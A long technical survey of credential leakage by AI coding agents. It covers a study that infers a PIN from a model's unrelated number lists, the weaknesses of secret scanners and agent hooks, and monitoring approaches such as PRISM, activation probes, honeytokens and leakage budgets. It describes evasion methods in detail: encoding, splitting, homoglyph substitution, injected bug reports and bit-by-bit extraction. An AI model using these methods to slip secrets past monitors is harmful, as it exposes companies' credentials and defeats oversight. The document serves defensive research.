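In all these cases, the secret itself left the agent. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya et al., November 2026) shows that an output can reveal something about a secret without containing any of it. Everything in the context can affect the probability of each next token, so a password can slightly change what the model writes about something else.

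The researchers put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and told the model not to reveal it. They then asked it for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999. The attacker in this study sees only the lists of numbers but has a copy of the model and knows the rest of the prompt.

To test a candidate PIN, the attacker inserts it into the prompt and calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the observed list. The model doesn't write a new list. Instead, the attacker feeds it the old one token by token and reads off the probability it assigns to each token. The score for a list y of T tokens and a candidate PIN s is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

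ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | c(s), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here c(s) is the prompt with the candidate inserted, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the list. Averaging keeps longer lists from counting more than shorter ones. The attacker adds the scores from all the lists and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has only two tokens. The model would give them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 if the PIN were 1234, and 0.02 and 0.04 if it were 8675. The scores, which are the averages of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, are −3.45 and −3.57, so the list slightly favours 1234. Chance could easily produce so small a difference, but the evidence would be much stronger if twenty lists also favoured 1234.

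With only one list, the method chose correctly among five options (four PINs and no password) 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Its accuracy stayed above 73% after the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it by one digit.

They then tried to find 50 new PINs among all 10,000 possibilities, using about 20 filtered lists per PIN. Scoring every candidate on every list would have taken about 200,000 runs of the model per PIN, so they used a search that narrowed the field to about 300. The correct PIN came first for 24 of the 50 and was in the top five for 36. An attacker who could try five PINs before being locked out would get in 72% of the time. A filter that looks for the PIN or a near copy could not have stopped this, because the lists contained neither.

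Stronger secrecy instructions reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a repeat of the five-way test, accuracy was 79.2% with the ordinary instruction, 60.0% with an instruction not to let the password affect the numbers, 50.4% with an instruction to act as if there were no password, and 44.0% with a warning of an audit for leaks. Even 44.0% is more than twice the chance rate. A model can follow an instruction not to write the PIN, but it cannot reliably ignore text it has already read.

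### Why the result does not carry over to API keys

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, so it contains only log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information. A random key of 40 letters and digits contains 40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238 bits, which means it has about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible values, too many for anyone to score them all.

An attacker might try to work out a key piece by piece instead. If each list leaked as much information as it did for the PINs the method found, recovering all 238 bits would take about 360 lists. The attacker would probably need more, because a numerical PIN may affect a list of numbers more than a key of letters and digits would affect ordinary prose. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave alphanumeric credentials and free-form text to future research.

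The number of candidates the attacker has to consider matters, not the length of the secret. `j3ffAlb3rts0n` has thirteen characters, but it is a disguised name, and an attacker with a list of 10,000 likely passwords would have about as many candidates to consider as for a PIN. It is unknown whether the method works on such passwords.

The attacker's need for the model's weights is a greater obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their main commercial models, and scoring Qwen's lists with a different model worked much less well. A company that runs an open-weight model is more exposed, because the attacker can download the same model. The attacker also needs the prompt or a close approximation. Getting one is realistic for a chatbot with a short, fixed system prompt, but a coding agent's context may contain thousands of lines of private files and tool results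 that the attacker has never seen.

The method was also weaker on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. It also needs outputs that can plausibly vary. When the researchers asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the model wrote nearly the same list every time, and accuracy fell to chance. The password in the nightly job is far more likely to leak through a message that contains it.

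## Why secret scanners miss secrets in the context

Secret scanners are programs that search text for credentials. They are older than coding agents, and many companies run one on every code change. A typical set-up would miss the password `j3ffAlb3rts0n` in the agent's context, partly because it doesn't look like a credential and partly because nobody runs the scanner on that text.

### How a scanner recognises a credential

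Credentials are easiest to find when the issuing service chose their format. For example, a classic GitHub access token is `ghp_` followed by 36 letters and digits. A scanner searches for this format with a regular expression, which defines a text pattern, and reports every match. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for particular services and ten generic ones for things like private keys and database addresses. GitHub also uses an AI model to look for ordinary passwords.

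A database password has no format of its own, so scanners look at the text around it. The documentation for *detect-secrets*, an open-source scanner from Yelp, describes a keyword detector that ignores the value and searches for variable names that suggest a secret. The detector would probably flag the vault's result, where the field is called `password`. According to the documentation, it misses `login = "hunter2"` because "login" is not one of its keywords.

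Pattern-based scanners can miss a secret because of small details in the text around it. Debian's *generic.toml*, a test file for the scanner Gitleaks, contains a rule that looks for a word such as "token" or "password", then a separator such as a colon or an equals sign, then a value of at least ten characters. The value must end at a quotation mark, a space, a semicolon or a similar boundary. `"password": "j3ffAlb3rts0n"` fits this rule, but "The password is j3ffAlb3rts0n" does not, because it has no separator. A value followed by a comma does not fit either, because the rule doesn't accept a comma as a boundary. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) tested Gitleaks by varying only the character after a credential. Gitleaks rejected eight of sixteen characters that often appear there in real source code.

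Some scanners also check whether a credential works. TruffleHog, another widely used scanner, recognises more than 800 types of secret and tries to log in with each one it finds, according to its documentation (Truffle Security, *TruffleHog*). It labels the result "verified", "unverified" or, if something such as a network fault prevented the check, "unknown".

Leon's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* explains why these checks are hard. One service returns an error for a valid key if its owner has used up an allowance, while another returns "OK" for almost everything and puts the actual result in the response text. To check a database password, TruffleHog has to build a full connection address and contact the database. In the running example, it would need the user name and host as well as the password, and a scanner outside the company's network probably couldn't reach the database. GitHub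 doesn't offer validity checks for passwords or generic patterns.

### The entropy of the example password

Many scanners also measure how random a string looks, using Shannon entropy per character:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. The score ranges from 0, for a string of one repeated letter, to log₂ n, for a string of n different characters.

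In `j3ffAlb3rts0n`, nine of the thirteen characters appear once, while "3" and "f" each appear twice. The score is therefore

H = 9 × (1/13) × log₂ 13 + 2 × (2/13) × log₂ (13/2) ≈ 2.56 + 0.83 = 3.39 bits

The maximum for thirteen characters is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

| Scanner | Entropy threshold | Result for the password |
|---|---|---|
| detect-secrets, Base64-type strings | 4.5 by default | Too low |
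| detect-secrets, hexadecimal strings | 3.0 by default | Does not apply, because the password has letters beyond "f" |
| Gitleaks, generic secrets | 3.5 | Too low by 0.11 |
| TruffleHog, optional filter for unverified results | 3.0 suggested as a starting point | High enough, if a detector has already found it |

No thirteen-character password can reach 4.5 bits, however random it is, because that score requires at least 23 different characters (2⁴·⁵ is about 22.6). A password of this length can meet the Gitleaks threshold, but this one falls below it because two of its characters are repeated. Changing the second "3" to a "4" would raise the score to 3.55, and Gitleaks would report the password.

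Such a small change hardly makes the password harder to guess. This kind of entropy measures only how evenly a string uses its characters, so `abcdefghijklm` gets 3.70 bits, the maximum for 13 characters. When Yelp (2018) introduced detect-secrets, it acknowledged that entropy would miss "inherently bad passwords", since the measure assumes some randomness. Length rules exclude other passwords. GitGuardian's *Generic high entropy secret* detector requires at least sixteen characters, although GitGuardian also looks for generic passwords in other ways.

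*Rare Not Random*, by Gitleaks author Rice, proposes a newer test that handles short passwords better. It divides a string's length by the number of tokens a language model's tokenizer splits it into. Random strings take more tokens than ordinary words, so a low score suggests a secret, with 2.5 as Rice's suggested cut-off. The tokenizer Rice used never puts letters and digits in the same token, so it splits `j3ffAlb3rts0n` into at least seven tokens. The password's score is at most 13/7, or about 1.9, which is below the cut-off, so it counts as a likely secret.

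Rice tested this idea on CredData, a collection of labelled strings from real code repositories. The token test kept 98.6% of the true secrets, against 70.4% for entropy with a threshold of 3.5. The announcement of Rice's new scanner, Betterleaks, quotes these figures, but they apply only to strings already selected by other means. Run as a complete scanner, Betterleaks found 87% of the secrets with the token test and 69% with entropy. The token test still misses passwords such as `password123`, because they are made of common words and numbers.

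### Text that never reaches the scanner

Companies usually scan stored material. GitHub scans repositories, and TruffleHog can also search container images, cloud storage, chats, wikis and logs. The agent's context is temporary text that passes from the harness to the model provider. The agent can read the password and repair the job without creating a commit or file that these scans would cover. When GitGuardian (2026) launched a product for coding agents in April, it also noted that prompts, command output and MCP calls bypass repository controls. The debug output that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills also reaches the model provider through the context.

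Some of the text does get stored, for instance in a saved session, and a scanner that searches the developer's disk could find it. But scanners often skip files to reduce false alarms. According to *Secrets detection*, the documentation for a scanner from the code-checking software company Sonar, every rule ignores Markdown (`.md`) files and several other types. Agents' notes and the written instructions in skills are often Markdown files. The scanner would not report a secret in one of them, even if it had the format of a well-known API key.

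HashiCorp's own scanner, Vault Radar, searches "supported data sources" for leaked secrets and can report its findings to an AI model. HashiCorp's *Security considerations for the Vault Radar MCP server* argues that secrets cannot leak through Radar because it does not store them, but a tool can leak a secret without storing it. The Vault MCP server in the running example doesn't need to store the password to pass it to the model.

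### Scans that come too late

A scan of a saved session can find a credential only after the agent has sent it to the model provider. If the scan runs once a night, it finds a leaked credential twelve hours after the leak on average. The scan is still worth running because the company can then replace the credential, possibly before a thief uses it.

But thieves are often faster. In the Dragos study, they tried the first stolen cloud keys within hours. McDaniel reports that the tests seemed automatic and that one attacker confirmed stolen keys with ARTEX, an AI tool for breaking into systems. Microsoft observed a separate case in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub to taking data out of a cloud vault in about five minutes. A nightly scan would almost certainly not have run in that time.

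Scanners can act earlier when data passes through them before reaching its destination. GitHub's push protection checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it finds a supported secret. This works because every upload passes through GitHub. When a harness sends text straight to a model provider, no scanner checks the text on the way unless someone adds one.

### Encoded, split and reworded secrets

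Even a scanner that runs in the right place at the right time can fail to recognise a secret. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which studies how to detect leaks from inside the model, lists encoding, paraphrase, substituted characters and slow leakage over several turns as ways to evade a check on the output. For example, an agent could replace the "A" in a password with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. A person could still read and retype the password, but a search for the original string would fail.

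Scanners have begun to undo common encodings. GitHub recognises some types of key in Base64, including Amazon's and Anthropic's. Rice says in *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks* that Betterleaks can by default find secrets encoded two or three times. But the scanner still has to recognise the decoded string. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* gives an example that its detector misses because the decoded value is too short, even though it is one character longer than `j3ffAlb3rts0n`.

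Encoding a password can make a scanner more likely to flag it. The Base64 form, `ajNmZkFsYjNydHMwbg==`, has an entropy of 4.02 bits, which is above the Gitleaks threshold, while the original password is below it. If the encoded password appeared after `password=`, the sample Gitleaks rule would report it. An attacker could avoid this by having the agent write the encoded password in an ordinary sentence.

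Splitting a secret defeats most patterns because each scan covers only a fragment. Some credentials come in two parts, such as an Amazon key's public identifier and its secret half. In one test in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, the detection rate for Amazon credentials was zero when the identifier appeared alone and 100% when the secret half appeared with it. An agent that sent the two halves in separate messages might avoid a scanner that would have caught them together.

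### Scanners inside the agent loop

Defenders of scanning can argue that much of this problem comes from where scanners run. TruffleHog, Betterleaks and Sonar's scanner can all take text directly from another program, without a repository. A harness could therefore scan every tool result before adding it to the context, while the text is still on the machine.

A scanner can also recognise a secret more easily on its way into the context than on its way out. The vault returns the password in its original form, in a field called `password`, before the model can encode or reword it. There are exceptions, since an injected instruction could make the agent run a command that encodes a file before printing it.

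Several companies now sell this kind of scanning. Their products use hooks, which are points where the harness pauses to run another program. GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* describes hooks at three stages: when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs, and after it runs. The first two can usually block a secret before the model receives it. The third can keep a secret from reaching the model only if the harness lets the hook replace the tool's output, and many harnesses do not.

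The table compares two vendors' hooks when a tool's output contains a secret that the scanner recognises.

| Agent | GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Withholds output from shell commands and file reads, but only notifies the developer about MCP results | Hooks run only on prompts and before file reads or writes |
| Codex | Withholds the output of every tool | Redacts the secret or replaces the output |
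| Cursor | Notifies the developer | Hooks run only on prompts and before file reads |
| Copilot CLI | Notifies the developer | Hooks run only on prompts and before file reads |

The agent in the running example works in VS Code, where GitGuardian's hook can also only notify the developer when a tool result contains a secret. The hook allows the tool call that reads the password because the call contains only a path. It then scans the result and may raise an alert, but the model receives the password anyway. If the model then copies the password into a command, the hook can block that command. GitGuardian advises replacing the password in this situation because the model provider will already have it.

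Codex handles the same read better because the hook can withhold the result. The model instead receives a message suggesting ways to keep the secret out of the next output, such as moving it to a secrets manager. That suggestion is little help here because the password came from Vault, which is already a secrets manager. Codex also writes the original output to a session file on the developer's disk, and no hook can prevent this.

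Sonar claims that its Claude Code integration blocks any operation that would expose a secret, but neither hook it lists would scan a password that arrives from a vault through MCP. Its Codex integration does scan tool output.

Hooks can also stop working without much notice. If GitGuardian's hook can't scan an action, for instance because the developer's login has expired or GitGuardian's server doesn't respond, by default it gives a warning and lets the action proceed, though a company can choose to block such actions instead. Sonar's hooks block the action if the login or the scanning program is missing, but on several agents they let it proceed if the scan fails partway through.

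GitGuardian's hooks send the text they check to GitGuardian's servers for scanning, so another company receives it. The hooks also report the arguments of each MCP call. Sonar's scanner runs on the developer's machine, so scanning doesn't send the text to anyone else.

### How well scanners find secrets in agent output

Neither vendor's documentation gives a detection rate for its hooks, and there appears to be no independent test of them. GitGuardian reports that on its own developers' machines, about one block in eight involved a credential that the issuing service had confirmed was no longer valid. It has stopped blocking those. This figure measures unnecessary interruptions, not how many secrets the hooks miss.

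Tests of ordinary scanners on other kinds of text give very different results. *IssueGuard* (2026) tested these scanners on GitHub issue reports, which mix prose with logs and code. Recall is the share of real secrets that a scanner finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | 93.9% | 55.4% |
| Gitleaks | 90.2% | 49.1% |
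| IssueGuard | 92.9% | 92.5% |

IssueGuard, the paper's own tool, uses a small language model to judge the text around each candidate secret. The paper says that existing scanners do not cover issue reports, although TruffleHog has an option to scan issue comments. It also found that pattern-based scanners can find most secrets in free text, but with about one false alarm for every real secret. A security team might accept that rate in a weekly audit, but a developer whose agent stops at every false alarm may well turn the scanner off.

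Tapwal and colleagues tested scanners on the output of their four-agent pipeline and found far worse results, with a reported recall of 7.0% for TruffleHog and 27.9% for detect-secrets. Each figure equals the fall in the leak rate across all tasks, including the 28.8% that never leaked anything, so it is not recall in the usual sense. The last column of the next table corrects for this by counting only the tasks that leaked without a defence.

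| Defence | Tasks with a leak | Leaked secrets per task | Leaking tasks fully stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 11.52 | – |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 5.97 | 9.8% |
| LLM judge | 63.1% | 3.36 | 11.4% |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 0.45 | 39.2% |

The scanners removed many more secrets than the recall figures suggest. TruffleHog cut the number of leaked secrets by about half and detect-secrets by 96%. But they usually missed at least one secret in a task, and a thief may need only one. The language model that judged finished outputs did little better than TruffleHog. Its results also match those of a separate "basic guardrail" in every column, which casts some doubt on both.

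The two studies' results probably differ more because of the secrets than because of the kind of text. Tapwal and colleagues invented credentials for a simulated company, and TruffleHog has little to recognise in a made-up key that lacks a real service's format. They ran every scanner with its standard settings and report no false alarms, whereas about half of TruffleHog's and Gitleaks' alerts on issue reports were false. A company can learn more by testing a scanner on the kinds of credential its own agents can reach, including a few weak passwords.

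### Matching against the vault's own values

A company that keeps its secrets in a vault can search the agent's output for the exact values instead of guessing what secrets look like. This would find `j3ffAlb3rts0n` in any sentence, regardless of its entropy or the punctuation after it. The harness could add each value to the search list when the vault releases it, which would also cover passwords that exist for only an hour.

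Tapwal and colleagues include a version of this as a fallback in their own detector. It works as follows:

1. The software breaks each registered secret into overlapping runs of eight characters. The example password has six, from `j3ffAlb3` to `lb3rts0n`.
2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each run and stores only the hashes, so the list does not contain the secrets in plain text.
3. It breaks the agent's output into runs of eight characters in the same way, hashes them and looks for matches.

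This check also catches some partial leaks, such as the fragment `j3ffAlb3rt`, which contains three of the password's six eight-character runs. It misses the password when the agent splits it into `j3ffAl` and `b3rts0n`, because both pieces are shorter than eight characters. It also misses the Base64 form, which shares no run with the original. Tapwal and colleagues leave encoded and fragmented leaks to future work.

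The software could also register encoded forms, but there are many of them. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so a password inside a longer text takes one of three forms, depending on its position. Hexadecimal, reversed text and repeated encoding would each add more, and an attacker can always ask for a form that nobody has registered.

A short secret such as a four-digit PIN has no eight-character run to match, and searching for the whole PIN would also match many harmless numbers. A secret that contains a common word can cause false alarms too. If the password is `password2026`, the first run is the word "password", so the check would flag almost any discussion of logins.

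The list of hashes also needs protection. There are 62⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible runs of eight letters and digits. A powerful graphics card can compute about ten billion of these hashes a second, so it could try every run in about six hours. Because the runs overlap, a thief who recovered one would need at most 62 guesses for the next character. A keyed hash, like the one in Vault's audit log, would prevent this unless the thief also got the key.

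### The same string in authorised use and theft

Correctly identifying a password doesn't show whether it is being misused. To test the login, the agent may run a command that sends the password to `db.internal.example.com`. After reading a false bug report, it may run the same command with the address of an outsider's server. Both commands contain the same valid password, so a scanner that blocks every match would stop the test as well as the theft, while one that ignores passwords in database commands would allow both.

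The two commands differ in where they send the secret, so a company could list the permitted destinations for each secret and block it everywhere else. The list for the example password might contain only the database's address and port. Chen and colleagues applied a similar test by hand when they decided which skills to clear.

Checking whether a secret is going to an approved destination works less well when many people can read what is sent there. A company may allow its agent to send a GitHub token to GitHub, but posting the token in a public issue would still expose it. The check would need to distinguish a token that the harness uses to log in from one that appears in the text of a post.

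The destination may also be missing from the text that the scanner reads. If the agent runs a script that takes the database's address from a configuration file, the command contains only the script's name. A firewall would detect the address when the script connected, but it could not detect whether the script sent the password if the connection were encrypted.

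## Detecting a leak while the model is writing

A scanner checks existing text, but a monitor can also look for a leak while the model is writing, when only part of the password `j3ffAlb3rts0n` has appeared, or even before the model writes its first word. Researchers have tried four methods, which need different kinds of access.

| Method | What it observes | Access it needs | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
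| Token monitoring | The text so far and the model's probabilities for the next token | Token probabilities and control over the output | Before the secret is complete |
| Activation probe | Numbers the model computes internally | The running model | Before the first output token |
| Honeytokens | Fake credentials that turn up in the output, or that someone tries to use | The ability to add text to the context | Once a decoy appears or someone uses it |
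| Leakage budget | All the outputs of a conversation | The outputs and the real secrets | Usually after several turns |

A company that uses a commercial model over the internet can plant honeytokens and keep a budget, but it normally can't read the model's internal numbers and may not get token probabilities.

### How PRISM scores each token

PRISM, the detector that Tapwal and colleagues built, relies partly on how a model's token probabilities change when it copies text. In an ordinary sentence, many words could come next, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens. When it copies a fixed string from its context, one token is nearly certain at each step. After writing `j3ffAl`, a model copying the example password gives almost all its probability to the token that continues it.

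PRISM measures this uncertainty as the entropy of the next token, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1/log V) Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and P(v) is the probability of token v. (The entropy that secret scanners use describes the characters in a finished string, while this one describes the model's uncertainty before it writes.) If the model gives the correct next token a probability of at least q, Tapwal and colleagues prove that

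H ≤ [h(q) + (1 − q) log(V − 1)] / log V

where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). Entropy is highest when the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens. With q = 0.9 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the limit works out at about 0.13, although the paper gives 0.153.

The proof shows that confident copying requires low entropy, but low entropy doesn't prove that a model is leaking a secret. A model is just as certain when it closes a bracket or repeats a file name. In the training runs, entropy averaged 0.094 for outputs that leaked a secret and 0.183 for clean ones. Each group had a standard deviation of 0.14, so they overlapped heavily.

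PRISM therefore combines 16 signals, including low entropy, text that looks like an identifier, words associated with credentials, and recent tool use. It multiplies each signal by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. PRISM lets the token through if the score is below 0.30, replaces it with a placeholder if the score is at least 0.30 but below 0.60, and stops the output if the score is 0.60 or higher.

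Training gave seven of the 16 signals a weight of zero, including every signal based on the model's internal state, and removing all seven changed none of the results. Text that looks like an identifier got the largest weight, followed by a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, and then low entropy. Half of the concentration measure is computed from entropy, so PRISM partly counts the same signal twice.

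### PRISM's results on 2,000 tasks

Tapwal and colleagues trained PRISM on 195 tasks at a simulated healthcare company and tested it on 2,000 tasks at a simulated payment company with different secrets. PRISM reduced the share of tasks that leaked from 71.2% to zero. The best alternative, a model trained to mark sensitive passages in finished text, let 15.0% of tasks leak. PRISM added an average of 5.5 milliseconds per task.

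The paper reports a precision of 1.000, meaning no false alarms, and a recall of 0.712. Taken literally, that recall would mean that PRISM missed more than a quarter of the leaks. The paper gives two explanations for how this fits with zero leaks:

- One appendix says that recall counts only leaks caught during generation, before a final check that compares the output with hashes of the real secrets. But another appendix says that removing this check still leaves no leaks.
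- A later appendix says that recall counts suspicious passages, and that PRISM can miss some of these and still stop the complete secret from getting out.

A simpler explanation may be that recall here means the fall in the leak rate across all tasks, since the two figures match for both PRISM and the scanners. PRISM cut the leak rate from 71.2% to zero, so no method could score higher on that measure, and PRISM's recall in the usual sense would be 100%. The paper doesn't confirm this.

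The precision of 1.000 is harder to accept. According to the paper, 30.8% of the clean tasks had risk scores between 0.65 and 0.75, which is high enough for PRISM to stop the output. In a separate test on 200 tasks, precision was 0.864, so about one alarm in seven was false. PRISM also reportedly left 89.3% of outputs unchanged, but it can't have stopped leaks in 71.2% of tasks by changing only 10.7% of outputs.

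A stage-by-stage analysis raises doubts about what PRISM detects. In 18 of 25 interventions, it first stopped the planner, the first agent in the pipeline, which had not retrieved any secrets and so had none to copy. Tapwal and colleagues count this as early prevention, and stopping the planner does prevent later leaks. But PRISM must have been reacting to something other than a copied secret, perhaps the wording of the task. In ordinary work, the same reaction could stop an agent that was about to do its job safely.

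Token probabilities may also matter less than the theory suggests. In a 200-task test, a text-only version of PRISM leaked in 1.4% of cases. A version without the main text patterns missed 4 of 26 leaking tasks. The text-only version needs no special access to the model, so a harness could run it on a commercial service's output as it arrives.

PRISM also detected at least 95.9% of secrets after eight kinds of disguise, such as added spaces or hexadecimal encoding. The researchers seem to have disguised the secrets in existing outputs. An attacker would instead have the model write the disguised secret directly, which could change the model's probabilities. The paper leaves such attacks to future work.

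### Activation probes

As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these activations. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar test whether a probe can tell that a model is about to reveal a credential before the model writes anything.

The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, where they can reflect both the password and the attacker's text. Reading them at the password itself doesn't work because, in the models tested, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. If the vault returns the password first and the agent reads a hostile bug report afterwards, the password's activations are the same as they would have been without the report.

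The method has three steps:

1. The researchers record activations from the last quarter of the layers on 500 harmless prompts, and compute the average and normal variation of each number.
2. For a new prompt, they measure how far each layer's activations are from that average, relative to the normal variation.
3. A small neural network combines these distances into a score.

On Qwen-7B, an open-weight model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.998, while searching the output for the secret reached 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe falsely flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts.

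Chauhan and Revankar warn that the result comes from controlled conditions. They knew where each credential was and chose the reading positions accordingly, and they did not test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The comparison with text search also favours the probe. A text search can only find a secret that the model has written, so it scores badly on attacks that the model ignored, whereas the probe gets credit for recognising them.

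In a broader test on public collections of attacks, the probe caught 88% of them. If one request in a thousand were an attack, then among 100,000 requests the probe would catch 88 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,500 harmless requests, or about 17 false alarms for each attack caught.

A probe can also score highly by learning the wrong pattern. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that researchers often take their harmless examples from other moments in the attacked conversations. A probe can then do well by recognising the position, length or formatting of a message. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, reach a similar conclusion about a different probe with the same score. Their labels recorded whether a page contained an injection, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the probe could predict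 whether an attack would succeed.

Probes can run on large models with little extra computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained one on more than a million labelled passages to detect people using a model for hacking. With false alarms limited to 5% on a set of difficult harmless sessions, the probe found 93.1% of harmful passages, while a second language model that read the text found 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. The study did not cover credential leaks, but a similar probe for them would probably need about as little computation.

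Probes may work less well on coding agents, because *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that they struggle with long contexts and many-turn conversations, and a coding session usually has both. The operator also has to decide what happens if a probe fails or responds too slowly. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, lets operators choose whether the output continues or stops. Anthropic says that probes, like training and system prompts, affect what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do.

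### Honeytokens and the chance of catching a thief

The harness adds fake credentials, called honeytokens, to the context and watches for them in the output. No legitimate reply needs a honeytoken, so if one appears, something has gone wrong. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Suppose the context contains m real secrets and k decoys, and an attacker gets the agent to reveal one of them at random. The chance that it is a decoy is k/(m + k). If the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability b, then

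P(detection) = k/(m + k) × (1 − b)

With two real secrets, eight decoys and a miss rate of 5%, the chance of detection is 8/10 × 0.95 = 76%. In 20% of cases, the attacker gets a real secret unnoticed. In the remaining 4%, the detector misses a decoy, which is worthless to the attacker. With 18 decoys, the chance of detection rises to 85.5%, but no number of decoys can raise it above 95%.

An attacker who takes more than one credential is easier to catch. With eight decoys, taking two strings at random would set off the alarm about 96% of the time if the detector's misses are independent. The alarm protects the real secrets only if the harness checks the output before sending it. Otherwise, the company learns from the alarm that it needs to replace them.

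The formula fails if the attacker can tell which credentials are real. In the running example, the vault returns the password next to the database's address, and the agent uses it to log in. The attacker could inject a request for "the password that worked", which would reduce the chance of picking a decoy to almost zero. This is hard to avoid if the agent has to choose the right password, because the attacker can refer to whatever clue the agent uses. Without a clue, the agent might try a decoy and set off a false alarm.

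Decoys also have to look real. Chauhan and Revankar generate them with a model that learns which characters tend to follow one another in each type of credential. The model works best for random keys. It can't reliably reproduce a checksum, because a checksum depends on the whole string, and its decoys would look out of place beside a disguised name such as `j3ffAlb3rts0n`. Chauhan and Revankar also add random noise during training, which limits how much the decoys reveal about any one real credential but doesn't guarantee that they look real.

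A decoy can also raise an alarm outside the agent. Thinkst's *A "Safety Net" for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes fake Amazon keys that have no permissions but trigger an alert when someone tries them. This works even if the agent encoded the key or split it between messages, since the thief has to reconstruct it to use it. However, the alert comes only after the theft, and a thief who recognises the decoy will not try it. In February 2024, Ayrey announced in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* that the scanner could identify decoys from Thinkst's free service without alerting their owner. Thinkst's paid and self-hosted versions were not affected.

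### A leakage budget for a whole conversation

An attacker can also get a secret a little at a time. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes a question that makes the model write 0 if a code's first digit is even and 1 if it is odd. The answer looks harmless but reveals one bit. A four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits, so an attacker could recover it in 14 such questions.

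A leakage budget limits the total. In principle, the monitor adds up the information that each output Yₜ reveals about the secret S, beyond what earlier outputs revealed, and intervenes before the total exceeds a budget B:

I(Y₁; S) + I(Y₂; S | Y₁) + … ≤ B

The right budget depends on the secret. Ten of the 238 bits in a random 40-character key are of little use to a thief, but ten bits about a four-digit PIN cut the possibilities from 10,000 to about ten.

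No one can measure these amounts exactly for a large language model, so Chauhan and Revankar estimate them. After each turn, a small trained model receives the output along with the real secret context and 16 false ones, and picks the context the output came from. The more confidently it picks the real one, the higher the score. The maximum score for a turn is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, which corresponds to a perfect choice among the 17 contexts.

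This estimate is a lower bound, so the true leakage may exceed the budget even when the estimate doesn't. A guarantee would need an upper bound. The cap makes the problem worse, because a reply that contains an entire 40-character key scores at most 4.09 bits instead of 238. With a budget of 10 bits, the monitor needs at least three turns to reach the limit, and by then the secret may already have leaked. Chauhan and Revankar rely on their other detectors to catch large leaks.

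The test of the budget used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract a little information. The budget caught 90% of the attacks, on average at turn nine. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%, honeytokens caught 6% and a search for the secret caught none. With only 50 conversations, the true rate for attacks of this kind could be from about 79% to 96%. The attacks that succeeded came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the budget by starting a new conversation, unless the system keeps the total between sessions.

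Early leaks may be common. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tracked private details through 970 runs of multi-agent systems, each lasting up to 20 turns. About two-thirds of the first disclosures in messages, logs and other outputs happened by the third turn. A budget designed for slow leaks would do little to stop these early leaks.

Stronger guarantees require controlling what the model receives. *PlanTwin* (2026) puts software between private data and a cloud model, and uses fixed rules to count how much it reveals about each item. Once an item reaches its limit, the software withholds it. Over 58 tasks, this lowered the quality of the model's plans by 0.8%. However, the method works only when the model can use an abstract description of the data, and a login needs the exact password.

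*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proves a limit on the total leakage from a chain of agents. The proof assumes that each agent's own leakage is below a known limit and that the agents' secrets are independent of one another. The second assumption fails when two agents have read the same database password.

### Secrets in tool arguments

The tests in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* exclude credentials that the model puts in the arguments of a tool call. Chauhan and Revankar call this a "severe structural blind spot", because agents often use credentials in tool calls. If an agent tests a login at an outsider's address, the call sends the password to the outsider, but the agent's reply may never mention it.

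PRISM's result has a similar gap. Tapwal and colleagues count a leak only when a secret appears in the last agent's output, so their finding of zero leaks does not rule out the possibility that secrets left earlier through a tool call.

Monitoring needs to cover tool arguments because secrets often leak through them, as tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues showed. Ogundoyin and Ikram found fewer disclosures in tool arguments and memory than in messages, but an audit of messages alone would have missed those disclosures. In tests by Huang and colleagues, secrets leaked heavily through tool arguments only when prompts were hostile, which suggests that attackers may benefit most if monitoring skips this route.

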